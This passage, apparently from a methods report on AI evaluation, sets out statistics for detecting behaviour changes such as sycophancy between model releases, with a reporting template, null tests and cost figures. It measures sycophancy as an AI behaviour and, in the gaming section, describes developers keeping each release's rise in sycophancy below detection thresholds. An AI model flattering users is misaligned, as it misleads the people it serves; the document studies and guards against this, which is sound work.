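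Grynets and colleagues warn that a verdict of "no result" does not show that behaviour stayed the same. With five runs of each version, the equivalence bound is about 1.2 standard deviations even when the measured difference is zero. The evaluator should print this bound beside the verdict.

### Proficiency testing in laboratories

Laboratories have a similar problem when an organiser sends them identical samples to check their measurements, a practice called proficiency testing. Often nobody knows the true value for the sample, so the organiser uses the participants' average as the reference. ISO 13528, the international standard for the statistics of these tests, includes the uncertainty of the reference in each laboratory's score:

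z′ = (x − x_ref) / √( σ² + u² )

Here x is the laboratory's result, x_ref is the reference value, σ is the standard deviation that the organiser allows between competent laboratories, and u is the standard uncertainty of the reference value. A score beyond ±2 is a warning, and one beyond ±3 calls for action. Organisers may leave out u only if it is less than 0.3σ.

In the nine-model example, σ is 4 points and u is 4/√9, or 1.33. This is a third of σ, slightly too large to leave out. A panel of twelve would bring u below the limit. The new model's z′ is 8/√(4² + 1.33²), or 1.90, the same as its t in Crawford and Howell's test. The two formulas are identical when σ comes from the panel, but only the t-distribution allows for the error in estimating σ from nine models.

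Organisers often set σ in advance, according to how accurate the measurements need to be. An AI evaluator could do the same. If the evaluator had decided before testing that the standard deviation of sycophancy across chat models should be at most 3 points, the new model's z′ would be 2.4, which is a warning. The score would then show whether the model meets a requirement rather than whether it is unusual among existing models.

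### A reporting template

The template below uses the sycophancy example and assumes that the target's predecessor is not in the panel and scored 19% in the same round of testing. The last column shows which items have support in published guidance or practice and which follow from the statistics.

| Item | Entry in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models and reason for choosing them | Nine general-purpose chat models released in the past year; list fixed before the target was tested | Inferred |
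| Dates, versions and settings | All eleven models tested on the same five days in mixed order; versions, providers, prompts and temperature listed | International Network; mixed order inferred |
| Family relations | Four developers; with one average per developer, the threshold rises from 9.7 to 14.2 points if the spread stays the same | Inferred |
| Questions and repeats | 470 independent conversations per model, one run each; standard error 1.5 points for a typical reference | International Network |
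| Judge | Same version for every model; agreed with human labels on 184 of 200 transcripts | International Network |
| Between-model spread | 3.7 points (95% interval 2.2 to 7.6) | Inferred |
| Seed noise | Unknown; results apply only to the released weights | Inferred |
| Null test | References rerun a week later on all behaviours; 15 of 270 differences significant, 13.5 expected | *SPRING-5*; rerunning the whole panel inferred |
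| Result against the panel | 20%, within the prediction interval of 2.3% to 21.7%; minimum detectable shift 13.5 points (9 to 26) | Inferred |
| Result against the predecessor | Up 1 point, not significant; minimum detectable shift 7 points | Bedi and colleagues |
| Equivalence bound | Change from the predecessor no larger than about 5 points | Inferred |
| Behaviours tested | 30, all listed; false-discovery rate held at 5% | Inferred |
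| Released data | Question number, model, run and judge's score for every conversation | Chen, Qian and colleagues for the question list; scores inferred |

The evaluator should repeat the rows on spread, results and equivalence for each of the thirty behaviours, because a suite that detects changes in one may miss them in another. Readers can use the number of behaviours to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

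The reason for choosing each reference matters because one unusual model can hide a large change. If the evaluator added a tenth model that was sycophantic in 40% of conversations, the standard deviation would rise from 4 to 9.6 points, and the upper end of the prediction interval would rise from 21.7% to about 38%. A target that was sycophantic in 30% of conversations would then fall within the interval. Fixing the list in advance prevents an evaluator from adding such a model after seeing the target's score, and publishing every reference score lets readers recalculate the interval without it.

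For the null test, nine models and thirty behaviours give 270 comparisons in which nothing should have changed. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 13 or 14 should be significant. Sycophancy alone would give only nine comparisons, and even if none were significant, the false-alarm rate could be as high as a third. The 270 comparisons are not fully independent, since a fault on one day could affect many behaviours, but they are much more informative than nine.

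The equivalence bound comes from the 90% interval for the change since the predecessor, which runs from −3.2 to +5.2 points. With a tenth as many conversations, the bound would have been about 14 points.

Item-level scores let readers check all of this and run tests the evaluator did not think of, such as a paired comparison between two of the references. Chen, Qian and colleagues also recommend publishing a short table of how models failed. In their audit, badly formed output caused 30% of the smallest model's failures and fewer than 1% of Gemini's, a difference the accuracy scores did not show.

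Missing results belong in the released data too. When Grynets and colleagues tested database conversion, a single network outage caused 109 results to be marked as model failures. They now record such cases as inconclusive. They also score a system that does nothing, because they found that an empty conversion beat their AI agent on every headline measure they had published. Similarly, a model that returned only blank answers would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test.

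### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

Most of the template requires no extra testing. An evaluator who has tested nine references already has the data for the spread, the minimum detectable shifts and the equivalence bounds, and can write "unknown" beside seed noise. The null test is the main source of extra work. For each behaviour, testing eleven models takes 5,170 conversations, and rerunning the nine references adds 4,230. Grynets and colleagues estimate that repeats and control conditions make an evaluation two to three times as expensive.

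The cost depends heavily on the judge. Bedi and colleagues estimate that one update of MedHELM, with nine models and 35 benchmarks, costs at most $11,739 at May 2025 prices. About $7,300 of that pays for the AI judges, so cheaper reference models would reduce the total by less than one might expect. A null test adds to the cost, but the evaluator can combine its conversations with those from the first round, which doubles the data on each reference. Several targets tested in the same week can also share one panel.

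Developers whose references are confidential, for example because they include unreleased versions, can still publish the number of models, the average, the standard deviation and the standard errors, which are enough to calculate every threshold in the template. They can call the models A to I and mark which ones share a base model. Readers would have to trust that the developer chose the panel fairly, unless an outside auditor could see the names. Including a few public models would let others check part of the panel. If the questions are sensitive, developers can still release item-level scores by identifying each question by number without printing its text.

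A more serious objection is that developers could keep changes just below the published thresholds. If each release raised the sycophancy rate by 3 percentage points, a comparison with the previous release, at 470 conversations per model, would detect the increase only about one time in four or five. After four releases the rate would have risen from 12% to 24%, possibly without any of the comparisons detecting a change.

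Comparing every release with a fixed early version as well as the latest one is more effective than keeping the thresholds secret. Secrecy would not help much, since a developer can estimate the thresholds from the size of the test. With the same number of conversations, comparing with the early version would detect the 12-point rise almost every time, as long as the evaluator can still run that version.

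The evaluator can also reverse the burden of proof by setting a limit, such as 5 points, and approving a model only when the data rule out a larger rise, rather than flagging it when the data show a rise. Noise then counts against the developer. At 470 conversations per model and a rate of 20%, an unchanged model would pass only about 60% of the time, because its measured rise would have to be below 0.7 points. At 1,880 conversations it would pass nearly 99% of the time, so a developer who wanted approval would have good reason to pay for a larger test.

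### A version for small budgets

The International Network says it remains an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. Based on the arithmetic, they should probably give up the panel. A panel of four takes a lot of resources and detects little, since its threshold is 14 points even with 470 conversations per model. A comparison with the predecessor takes fewer resources and is much more sensitive.

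A minimal design could put the same 200 scenarios to the target and its predecessor on the same days, then rerun the predecessor on all 200 as a null test. That takes 600 conversations per behaviour. For a behaviour that occurs in 20% of conversations, the minimum detectable shift is about 8 points if pairing helps as much as Wang found for tests with right and wrong answers, and about 11 points if it doesn't help. The evaluator can calculate the actual figure from the paired results.

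The null test should cover the whole question set, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of noise. When Chen, Qian and colleagues estimated Gemini's rerun noise from 25 tasks, the 95% interval was 0 to 6 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.6 points when they used all 150.

Choosing a few behaviours in advance also lets evaluators detect smaller shifts with the same amount of data. Dividing the 5% significance level among three behaviours raises the minimum detectable shift from about 8 points to 9, while dividing it among thirty raises it to 11.

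The written report can then be short:

- the two models' versions and the dates of testing
- the number of scenarios and runs, and what the "±" covers
- the minimum detectable shift for each behaviour, with an equivalence bound for each "no change"
- the result of the null test
- the number of behaviours tested
- a file of scores for each question
- "unknown" for between-model spread and seed noise.
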